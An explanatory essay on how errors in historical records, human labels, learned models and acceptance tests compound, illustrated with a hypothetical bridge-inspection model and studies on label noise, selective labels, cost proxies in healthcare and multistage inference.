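# How errors in data, human judgement and tests compound when we predict the behaviour of complex systems

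## From past records to a prediction: where errors enter

A prediction about how a complex system will behave usually rests on several stages of earlier work. Somebody records past cases, and people look at those cases and write down how they interpret them. Engineers fit a model to these interpretations. An analyst decides what a test of the model should check and what a good result would mean, and the engineers then run the test. Any of these stages can be wrong. Because later stages use what earlier ones produced, a mistake near the start can reappear near the end, where it is much harder to recognise.

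In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley took records of births and deaths that a pastor had collected in the town of Breslau, smoothed the figures, and produced a life table, which showed how many people of each age were alive there. From it he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so calculate a fair price for a life annuity, which pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The English Crown was then selling annuities at one price for all ages, which undercharged the young and overcharged the old. Halley needed no theory of why people die. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, treat his table as an early case of the empirical law that unknown outcomes often follow the patterns of past ones. This law applies only if the new cases resemble the recorded ones, so anyone who priced English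 annuities from Halley's table had to assume that English buyers died at the same rates as people in a stable Continental town of about 34,000.

### What makes a system complex

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a rough description of a complex system rather than a formal definition: "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He pointed out that even someone who knows the properties of every part and the laws of their interaction may find it hard in practice to work out what the whole will do. In a bridge, for example, salty water can leak through a worn joint and corrode a bearing until it stops moving. The load then shifts onto members that the designer never meant to carry it. Knowing the strength of each beam is therefore not enough to predict when the bridge will need repair.

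Engineers can check the behaviour of many simpler machines against a specification. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that this fails for general-purpose AI systems, because there is no single task to check them against and verifying that they work on every input is no longer feasible. People have to predict such a system's behaviour from its past behaviour.

Conditions also change. A bridge that carried farm traffic may carry quarry lorries ten years later. Engineers call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those they used to build and test it.

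### A system that flags bridges

Suppose a highway agency wants a system that flags bridges in need of repair. The agency has years of inspection reports, each with photographs, measurements and an inspector's verdict. Its engineers set some of the reports aside, train a model on the rest until it reproduces the inspectors' verdicts, and then test it on the reports they set aside. The same inspectors wrote both sets of reports. The model matches enough of the verdicts to pass the test, and the agency now has to decide whether to send repair crews to the bridges it flags.

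The agency and its system are invented, but they are based on real practice. US standards require inspectors to visit every public highway bridge longer than 20 feet at least once every two years and to rate its main components from 0 to 9, as *BridgeEQA* (2025) explains. Researchers have long tried to predict those ratings, and *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) reviews a series of neural networks built to do so. *Edge-Based Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Autonomous FHWA Bridge Inspection Compliance* (2026) reports that work on the national bridge inventory has concentrated on modelling deterioration.

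The model predicts which bridges need repair, while the agency predicts how well the model will keep doing that once crews rely on it. These two predictions are easy to confuse. The passed test is evidence for the agency's prediction, and the strength of that evidence depends on every earlier stage.

### The five layers

We call each stage on the way to a prediction a layer. One layer is the records, which are whatever people wrote down, photographed or measured about past cases. They can be wrong because of what they leave out. If the agency's archive covers highways well and farm roads badly, the model will have little data to use for a bridge on a farm road. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this representation bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, which sorts the errors of machine learning by the stage at which they enter. *ECHO* (2025), a more recent treatment of the same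 stages, points out that even flawlessly sampled data carry the faults of the process that produced them. If an agency spent decades inspecting its richer districts more closely, its archive will reflect that unequal attention even if it is complete and accurate.

Somebody then has to judge what each record means. That judgement is the record's label, which the model learns to reproduce. The makers of ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs for training image-recognition systems, collected and labelled the pictures in separate steps. They first pulled candidate pictures from an online image search. Then, as Hardt and Recht recount, about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries decided whether each picture matched its search term. A bridge inspector records and judges a bridge's condition in one visit, so it is easy to forget that the conclusion in the report is an opinion.

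To test how far those opinions differ, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency for roads, had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten inspection tasks on seven test bridges, all with the same instructions and tools. FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports that the ratings spread over as many as five different values. The agency estimated that 68 percent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 percent within two. *BridgeEQA* summarizes the research as showing that experts typically agree to within one point, but on the FHWA's figures roughly one rating in three is more than one point from the average. Even a rating that every inspector agreed on would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one that matters. The agency wants to know which bridges need repair, and the rating records only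 how a component looked when an inspector compared it with a written scale.

The learned model can introduce an error that came from neither the archive nor the inspectors, by relying on a pattern that holds in the reports for the wrong reason. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. For example, if inspectors write longer reports about bridges that already worry them, a model could score well by using report length as a sign of their concern, while learning little about the steel itself.

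Before relying on the model, people give it an acceptance test, a check with a pass mark that a system must meet for release or use. IEEE's *Acceptance Testing*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, describes this as evaluating a system against specified requirements, under the conditions it will face in service. CWDS's *Validation / Acceptance Test*, a California state definition, adds that the result should let the user, or somebody else with authority, decide whether to accept the system. To score the model, the testers need reference answers, which the test treats as correct. The agency uses its inspectors' verdicts, so where a verdict is wrong, the test will mark a right answer as a mistake.

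The test rests on an analyst's decisions about what to measure, where to set the pass mark and what a pass means. The analyst can choose a sound measure of the wrong thing. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all average 62.5 percent performance. One fails in a pattern that depends on how winding the road is, and another in a pattern that depends on fog, so a careful operator could predict the bad trips and avoid them. Two others fail in no simple pattern, if in any. Someone who looked only at the average would rate all six equally. The bridge agency runs the same risk if its analyst chooses to measure overall agreement with the reports. Most bridges are in fair shape, so a model can agree with nearly all the inspectors' reports and still miss the few bridges that are close to failure.

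### Random and systematic error

The agency needs to know both where an error enters and how it behaves when somebody collects more data. The usual definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes shared reference documents on measurement. Its vocabulary (JCGM, 2012) defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

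One inspector rates a deck a point too low because the light is poor. Another rates a similar deck a point too high at the end of a long day. These errors are random and tend to offset each other over many reports, so a model that learns from all the reports can come closer to the average rating than a single inspector usually does. But if all the inspectors look at welds from the ground and miss fine cracks, their errors are all in the same direction, and ten more years of their reports would omit the same kind of crack. This is plausible, since FHWA concluded that in-depth inspections by eye alone are unlikely to find the specific kinds of defect for which agencies prescribe them.

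The agency's margin of error will not show that anything is wrong either. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) points out that nobody can allow for a systematic effect they have not recognised, although it still adds to the error. The agency's statisticians could correctly calculate a very narrow margin and still be wrong by several times that margin.

Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how people use the data. FHWA listed light, how rushed the inspectors were, and their fear of traffic among the factors that seemed to be associated with inspection results. A nervous inspector's mistakes might look random across all bridges, but might well look systematic if someone sorted the same bridges by how busy they are. JCGM also notes that a random component in one measurement may become a systematic component in a second measurement that uses the first result as input.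 Suppose engineers use one small batch of reports to set the cut-off at which the model raises a flag, and the inspectors happened to be lenient that week. Their leniency was due to chance, but the shifted cut-off biases every later flagging decision in the same direction.

Some specialists would drop the distinction between random and systematic errors. In *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, Colclough (1987) contrasts the orthodox account, which he thinks contains important confusions, with a "randomatic" theory that treats all errors as the orthodox account treats random ones. The dispute is mostly about how to combine uncertainties into a single figure. The bridge agency can still keep the distinction, because it needs to know whether more data of the same kind would help.

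### How an error passes from one layer to the next

A layer inherits an error when it passes the error on unchanged. For example, the inspectors miss the weld cracks and report those bridges as sound, so the model predicts that similar bridges are sound too.

Errors with separate causes can accumulate in the same prediction. The archive has few bridges on farm roads, the inspectors miss weld cracks, and the model relies on the length of the report. A bridge on a farm road with cracked welds and a short report could be missed for any of these reasons.

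A later stage can amplify an earlier error. Suppose that inspectors rate old truss bridges slightly too generously, by too little for anyone to notice in a single report. The model has to turn each graded estimate into a flag or no flag, and many of the trusses are only just bad enough to need repair. The small error moves most of the trusses across the cut-off, so the system flags hardly any of them.

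The remedy depends on which of these has happened. The agency can fix an inherited error only at its source, by having someone inspect the welds properly. Where errors have accumulated, correcting one will often disappoint because the others remain. Amplification is in a sense more hopeful, because a small correction to the truss ratings would bring back many flags.

*Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* describes a real project that stacked layers in this way. Researchers trained neural networks to generate past condition ratings from climate, traffic and population, then predicted future ratings from the generated ones. Any errors in the generated ratings became part of the data for the next step. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and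 the United States. They used the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which data problems cause harm later. They put the prevalence of cascades at 92 percent and found them to be delayed, hard to see and often avoidable. The interviews covered high-stakes fields such as health and conservation, so the figure indicates how common cascades are in that kind of work, not how much they reduce accuracy.

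### Agreement and truth

JCGM defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value, so the error depends on which reference is chosen. The agency has no record of each bridge's true state, so it compares the model's flags with inspection reports. Suppose an inspector misses a cracked weld and reports the bridge as sound. If the model also classes the bridge as sound, the test counts a correct answer. This is a shared error, in which one mistake affects two layers, so that they agree but are both wrong. The shared error doesn't lower the model's score, but a better model that found the crack would be marked wrong.

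How engineers divide their data affects which errors a test can expose. Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first division into training and test data to Woody Bledsoe, who received a set of handwritten characters from 50 people around 1960. He trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. It got about 60 percent of the characters wrong, a poor result, but one that showed how the program performed on handwriting from people outside its training data. Training and test data can also come from different populations. The makers of MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits from 1998, started with training digits from Census Bureau employees and test digits from high-school students. They mixed the two groups and split them again, which gave researchers a convenient benchmark for comparing methods but removed a ready-made test of how well a model trained on one population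 works on another.

The same inspectors wrote both halves of the bridge agency's data, so its test includes no unfamiliar inspectors. If the agency followed Bledsoe and held out all the records from some inspectors, it would detect individual inspectors' habits. It would probably still miss the cracks, because inspectors who learned from the same manual and look from the same distance tend to overlook the same things.

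So the agency's model could have passed its test in two different situations. In the first, the inspectors judged well and the archive resembles the bridges that the crews will meet, so agreement with the reports is good evidence that the flags will be right. In the second, the model copied the inspectors' mistakes and was then scored against those same mistakes. The score could be identical in both. When does a passed test justify a confident prediction about how a system will behave in use, and when does it show only that the layers are consistent with one another?

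## Errors in historical records and what a model learns from them

The bridge agency's archive can introduce errors into a model in four ways, and collecting more of the same data fixes few of them. Some labels may be wrong, as when an inspector passed a cracked bridge as sound. Some bridges may be missing, such as those on farm roads that nobody inspected. Some outcomes may be recorded only for bridges that somebody had already picked out. If the agency pays for an ultrasonic scan of the steel only where an inspector was worried, it knows nothing about the steel in the other bridges. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Finally, the archive may hold a proxy, such as last year's repair bill, instead of the condition the agency cares about.

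People often call all four "noisy data". That is unhelpful, because each fault does something different to a model and needs a different repair.

### What an ideal learner does with wrong labels

Take all the bridges that look alike in the archive, with similar photographs and measurements, and suppose that a share p of them really need repair. Inspectors miss a share m of the bad bridges and raise a false alarm on a share f of the good ones. A recorded defect can then come about in two ways. Either the bridge is bad and the inspector caught it, which has probability (1 − m)p, or the bridge is good and the inspector condemned it anyway, which has probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives

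recorded chance of a defect = f + (1 − f − m)p

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same expression. A model with unlimited data and no faults of its own would learn this recorded chance exactly, without ever observing p. Suppose it flags a bridge whenever a recorded defect is more likely than not.

If inspectors make both mistakes at the same rate e, the recorded chance becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when p does. With e = 0.2, a bridge whose true chance is 0.9 gets a recorded chance of 0.74, and one whose true chance is 0.1 gets 0.26. The errors pull the probabilities towards one half, but every yes/no decision made with a cutoff of one half is the same as it would be with perfect labels.

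Inspectors probably miss real damage more often than they report damage that isn't there, because cracks are easy to overlook. Suppose they wrongly record 5% of sound bridges as needing repair (f = 0.05) and miss 20% of the bridges that do need it (m = 0.2). If a bridge's true chance of needing repair is p, its chance of being recorded as needing repair is 0.05 + 0.75p. A model that flags bridges when this recorded chance exceeds 0.5 will flag a bridge only if p exceeds 0.6. In a district where rushed inspectors miss half of the bad bridges, the recorded chance is 0.05 + 0.45p. This only reaches 0.5 even for a bridge that is certain to need repair, so the model never flags any bridge there.

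The table adds the share of all labels that would be wrong if one bridge in ten needed repair.

| Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | Share of labels that are wrong | The model flags a bridge if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 6.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.5% | never |

The pattern of errors in an archive can matter more than their number. A model trained on an archive with 40 percent of its labels wrong leads to the right decisions, while a model trained on one with less than a quarter as many errors never recommends sending out a crew.

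If the agency knew m and f, it could correct much of this by moving the cut-off. In the rushed district it would flag any bridge whose recorded chance exceeds 0.275, which corresponds to a true chance of 0.5. But the archive doesn't contain m and f, so somebody has to estimate them by re-inspecting a separate sample of bridges in each district far more thoroughly than usual. A single statewide cut-off would not work, because unequal miss rates also put bridges from different districts in the wrong order. A bridge with a true chance of 0.6 in the careful district gets a recorded chance of 0.5, while one with a true chance of 0.9 in the rushed district gets about 0.46, so crews working down the list would visit the sounder bridge first.

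### When large datasets wash noise out

Many engineers would reply that the mistakes cancel with enough data, and a solid result supports this. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) explains that if the answers to a yes/no question are recorded wrongly at the same rate for "yes" and "no", and that rate is below one half, a model will approach the best possible decisions as its data grow, provided its estimates converge on the probabilities of the recorded answers. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related guarantee for unlimited data if the loss function, the penalty that training is designed to minimise, has a particular symmetry.

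Models can tolerate even more label noise when there are many possible answers. For K classes, *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that its method withstands evenly spread noise up to a rate of (K − 1)/K. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, accuracy would drop off only once more than 99.9 percent of the labels were noise. This is because the right class can still be the most common label if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

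How much error a model can tolerate in its records depends on how evenly the errors are spread across the wrong classes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states the general requirement that the most likely true class must also be the most likely recorded class. Bridge ratings run from 0 to 9, so if errors were spread evenly, a model could in principle learn the correct ratings despite an error rate of nearly 90 percent. In practice, an inspector who misjudges a 4 writes down a 5, and hardly ever a 9. If inspectors lean towards generosity and record slightly more than half of the 4s as 5s, the ideal learner will rate all such bridges 5.

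Even harmless noise increases the amount of data needed. Wrong labels shrink the recorded difference between good and bad bridges to 1 − f − m times its true size, and the number of cases needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. The agency would need nearly three times as many reports as with perfect labels if both error rates were 0.2, and about 25 times as many if both were 0.4.

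A large dataset therefore corrects for errors in the records when the errors are unrelated to the case, the correct answer is still recorded more often than any wrong one, and there is enough extra data to make up for the lost information. More reports from the rushed district would only make the model's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Wrong answers in the training of language models

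Researchers disagree about how well current AI models tolerate wrong labels. Much of the recent argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems and a program rewards it when its final answer matches a stored answer, which serves as the label. In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5 percent of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. If that were right, wrong labels would do little harm in this kind of training.

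In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software rejected correct answers written in a different format. Zhu and Kang re-checked the whole set with language models, inspected samples by hand, and removed 16.4 percent of it. This left 12,769 problems whose stored answers really were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 9 percent lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. Its score was about the same as when the program rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

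An untrained copy of the same model had produced these wrong answers, so they were far from random. During training, the model therefore earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, which reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang also tried a correction method based on the same idea as adjusting for m and f. They gave it the true error rates, but it didn't recover the loss. They point out that such methods assume errors are equally likely on every question, whereas in practice some questions are more prone to errors than others.

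Zhu and Kang then turned to mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for training models to turn plain questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62 percent). Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 percent higher than training on the originals. That is a serious loss, though I expect many readers would have guessed a larger one from so many errors.

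Some models tolerate wrong answers in their training data better than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted varying shares of the stored answers for two families of models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen models, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, still improved on mathematics and science despite the corrupted answers. Once half or more of the answers were wrong, Llama did markedly worse on mathematics, and Qwen did markedly worse on graph puzzles, which were rare in its earlier training. The problem would not have shown in Llama's training reward, which hardly changed with the amount of corruption, suggesting that the model was memorising the wrong answers.

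The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can improve on its starting point and still fall short of a model trained on clean data. Rahman and colleagues mostly examine the improvement, while Zhu and Kang measure the shortfall. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise, and even 10 percent wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percent. Both studies used tasks with a single checkable answer, so neither shows what happens when the label is a matter of opinion.

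### Cases that nobody recorded

Correcting labels cannot restore cases that were never recorded. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had built a model in India to predict where poachers would strike. After its release, rangers who patrolled the area told the team that the predicted locations were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Because there were few rangers, sending them to the wrong places risked leaving the poachers' actual targets unguarded.

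If cases are missing from an archive purely by chance, the only harm is that the archive is smaller. The harm is greater when the missing cases differ from the recorded ones in a way that matters. The same study describes models for detecting eye disease that were trained on spotless images and failed in clinics when there were specks of dust on the images. The training labels could all have been correct, but the clean dataset was incomplete because it left out images with dust. A few practitioners had learned to add flawed images on purpose, which lowered the quality of the dataset but made the models more reliable.

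### Outcomes recorded only for the selected

Selective labels are a kind of missing data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem with the standard example of bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial if released, but nobody can observe this for defendants the judge detains. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, credit, policing and wildlife conservation.

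A model trained on selected cases can rank the risks of other cases in the wrong order. Suppose an agency has 1,000 bridges that look clean in photographs and scans only 40 of them, because drivers reported strange noises. The archive doesn't record the noises. The scans find cracks in 20 of the 40. The agency also scans nearly all of its rusty bridges and finds cracks in a fifth of them. A model trained only on the photographs and scan results will learn that clean-looking bridges are cracked half the time and rusty ones a fifth of the time. It would then rate the other 960 clean-looking bridges as more likely to be cracked than the rusty ones, even though most of the 960 are fine.

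*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes what looks like this reversal in medicine. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a hospital emergency department. The models learned to predict whether a patient would need a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Doctors can establish this need only by cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test that patients had in 2,437 of the recorded visits. In 65,854 other visits, the patient had neither this test nor a stress test.

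The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among patients who had the invasive test, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, for whom the researchers checked the predictions against serious heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

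Schubert and colleagues attribute this to information that doctors have and the models lack. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only because something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is alarming. Many tested patients with a normal ECG therefore have heart disease, and a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. In a simulation where 70 percent of cases were invisible on the ECG, even a model that knew the exact risk among tested patients fell to 0.38 among the untested. The reversal appeared only when both testing was selective and some disease was invisible to the model.

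The researchers acknowledge that heart problems within 30 days are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, since some missed cases cause no such event and some events have other causes. The two sets of scores also measure different outcomes, so one model's drop from 0.740 to 0.381, for example, isn't a like-for-like comparison. Better evidence comes from models that the team trained on separate diagnoses at a second hospital and then applied to the same untested patients. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709, so an ECG can predict these events. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Serious events occurred in 34.3 percent of the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, against 5.7 percent of the tenth with the highest.

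The standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample give more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone didn't prevent the reversal. Weights that also used the doctors' hidden information did, but a real hospital would seldom have that information in usable form. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem in decisions such as a judge's, but obtains only partial answers without further assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections often fail even if the record contains everything the decision-maker saw, because if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, for example, there are no outcomes to reweight.

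### When cost stood in for illness

Bail data usually also rely on a proxy, because courts care about new crimes but can count only new arrests. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates this problem from selection, which arises because data on arrests after release exist only for people whom a judge released. A court could in theory remove the selection by releasing everyone for a year, but its data would still measure arrests rather than crimes.

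The best-documented case of a harmful proxy comes from a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this system. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. Outsiders rarely see inside such products, but the researchers had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later outcomes. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

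The system predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs in that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a test against actual costs would have found little wrong with the system.

The researchers then compared patients' scores with their health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport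 and work, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. Low spending could therefore reflect either good health or untreated illness.

To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients of both races were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The higher figure is an upper benchmark, not a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the system was meant to predict.

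In a more practical experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions, although all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Switching to a label that combined health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84 percent.

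A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because patients who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. Missed diagnoses would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may have been larger than the study found. The researchers accept that predicting cost was a sensible choice, since the programme existed partly to save money. The gap in care could arise without anyone making a careless mistake. Neither more data nor a better model would have helped, because a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the same gap.

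### How long the faults stay hidden

The study of data cascades by Sambasivan and colleagues gives some idea of how such faults are discovered. They interviewed practitioners by video for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020, before the current generation of language models, so the study is now a historical source too. Of the practitioners, 92 percent reported at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent reported two or more in a single project.

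The most common trigger of the cascades, reported by 54.7 percent of practitioners, was contact with a messy physical world, as when wind nudged a traffic camera or nobody serviced an eye scanner on time. A lack of expertise in the field concerned affected 43.4 percent. In some of these cases, engineers decided for themselves what counted as a correct label. Conflicting incentives affected 32.1 percent. One health worker in India had stopped taking care over data because good records didn't raise her pay, and some field workers invented entries. Poor documentation affected 20.8 percent, and one medical robotics team lost four months of data because of it.

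Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. Until then, teams had mostly measured how well the model fitted its data, and that fit can look excellent even when the data are wrong.

These percentages come from people's own accounts, which the researchers coded by theme, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. They also found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, so 92 percent isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry. It could be too high, because people with a painful story may have been keener to talk, or too low, because participants could only describe cascades they had already discovered.

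## Human judgement as a measuring instrument

Many of the labels in these cases came from human judgement, such as an inspector's rating or a doctor's diagnosis. Later in the same projects, reviewers judge whether a model's answers are good and managers decide whether to release it. In each role a person works like a measuring instrument, taking in a case and producing a reading. An engineer checks how far to trust a thermometer by comparing its readings with a known temperature and with one another. We can check people's judgements in the same two ways, though a known right answer is usually much harder to get.

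### Bias and variance

Suppose four inspectors rate a bridge deck 4, 5, 5 and 6. Engineers then take the deck apart and establish that the right rating was 4. The inspectors' bias is their average rating minus the right one, which is 5 − 4 = 1. Their variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their own average, which is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the right answer:

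mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here that gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which matches the average of the squares of the four errors, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The formula works because each inspector's error is the common bias plus that inspector's difference from the average. Those differences add up to zero, so the terms that multiply bias by difference cancel.

A second team rates the same deck 2, 4, 4 and 6. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 2, so a single inspector from this team has a mean squared error of 2, worse than one from the first team. But if the agency averages the ratings of n inspectors whose errors are unrelated, the variance is divided by n and the bias doesn't change. Two inspectors from the second team then have a mean squared error of 1, against 1.25 for two from the first. The agency should therefore hire from the second team if it can afford two inspectors per bridge, but from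 the first if it can afford only one.

The spread of ratings in the federal test of 49 inspectors corresponds to a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about one point. Averaging four independent ratings would reduce that to about half a point. Estimating the inspectors' bias would require a more accurate measurement of the same bridges.

Variance also arises because one inspector may be consistently stricter than another, and because the same inspector may give a different rating on a different day. A single round of ratings mixes these two sources. To separate them, the agency could show each inspector the same photographs twice, some weeks apart. This is worth doing if each district has only one inspector, because day-to-day variation mostly averages out over a few hundred bridges, but strictness shifts every rating in the district the same way and so becomes a bias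 for anyone using that district's records.

People can even contradict themselves about evidence they have just heard. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, asked people to weigh the same trial evidence in several ways that should have led to the same answer. People who had to combine a large body of evidence in their heads sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration and gave too much weight to testimony that repeated what they already knew. These inconsistencies disappeared when they answered questions about the individual steps of the argument. The research was about ordinary citizens who might sit on a jury, so it is weaker evidence about trained inspectors.

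### An event and a report of it

Schum and Martin's work on trials also supplies a notation useful for any kind of record. Let E stand for an event, such as a weld being cracked, and E* for somebody's report that it happened. A court only ever has E*. The textbook *Intelligence Analysis* uses the same notation and warns that people often reason from E when all they have is E*, and so ignore any doubt about the source.

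The textbook also separates two kinds of doubt about a human source. Competence depends on whether the source had access to the event and understood it, while credibility covers honesty, objectivity and accuracy of observation. A conscientious inspector who looks at a weld from the ground is credible but not competent to report on fine cracks, because the inspector is too far away to see them.

How likely E is, given E*, depends on how rare E is as well as on how credible the witness is, and Schum and Martin stress that the two interact. The inspectors in the earlier example catch 80 percent of bad bridges and raise a false alarm on 5 percent of good ones. If one bridge in ten is bad, 8 percent of all bridges are bad and reported as bad, and 4.5 percent are good but reported as bad, so a report of a defect is true about 64 percent of the time. If only one bridge in a hundred is bad, the same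 inspectors' reports of defects are true about 14 percent of the time.

The bridge agency's archive contains only E*. Treating E* as E may be harmless when a model learns from many reports whose errors cancel, but it is riskier when an analyst bases a chain of conclusions on a single verdict.

### The best-guess habit

Suppose a report is 70 percent likely to be true. If it is true, some hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, and if it is false, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.2. For example, the report might be that a weld is cracked and the hypothesis that the bridge needs closing. The hypothesis can be true by either route, so its probability is

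0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

Many people would say 0.8. They decide that the report is probably true, then reason as if it were certainly true, ignoring the 30 percent chance that it is false. Psychologists call this the best-guess strategy.

A second step might depend on the first in the same way. If the first bridge needs closing, a nearby bridge of the same design has a 0.8 probability of needing it too, and otherwise a 0.2 probability. The correct probability for the second bridge is then 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572. Someone who treats the likelier outcome at each step as certain still answers 0.8. Each step multiplies the correct probability's distance from 0.5 by 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, so after enough steps like these it is close to 0.5.

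Analysts who know about this problem sometimes correct for it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the chain. This gives the probability that every step holds, which underestimates the probability of the hypothesis, since the hypothesis can be true even when an earlier step fails.

| Steps after the report | Correct probability | Best guess | Multiplying along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
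| 1 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.8 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.8 | 0.358 |

The calculation assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. Schum and Martin found that, under this assumption, a weak link has the same effect wherever it sits in the chain, so a strong first step does not make up for a weak later one. If the assumption fails, evidence can support one step without supporting the conclusion that follows from it. For example, testimony that a defendant was at the scene may support the claim that he was there, and his being there may support his guilt. But whether the testimony supports his guilt also depends on what else the court knows about the witness.

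### Experiments on chains of inference

Psychologists began to study these chains closely in the early 1970s. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) gave the hypothesis about best guesses its name. Schum (1973), commenting on the journal issue containing that paper, saw a growing awareness that many important inference tasks involve a series of linked events.

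In an earlier pair of experiments, Schum, DuCharme and DePitts made evidence unreliable by flashing it so briefly that people couldn't be sure what they had seen. People drew conclusions that were too strong, and they overshot by more when the evidence would have been more telling if true. The experimenters concluded that people had missed the less obvious point that the same loss of reliability should weaken strong evidence much more than weak evidence.

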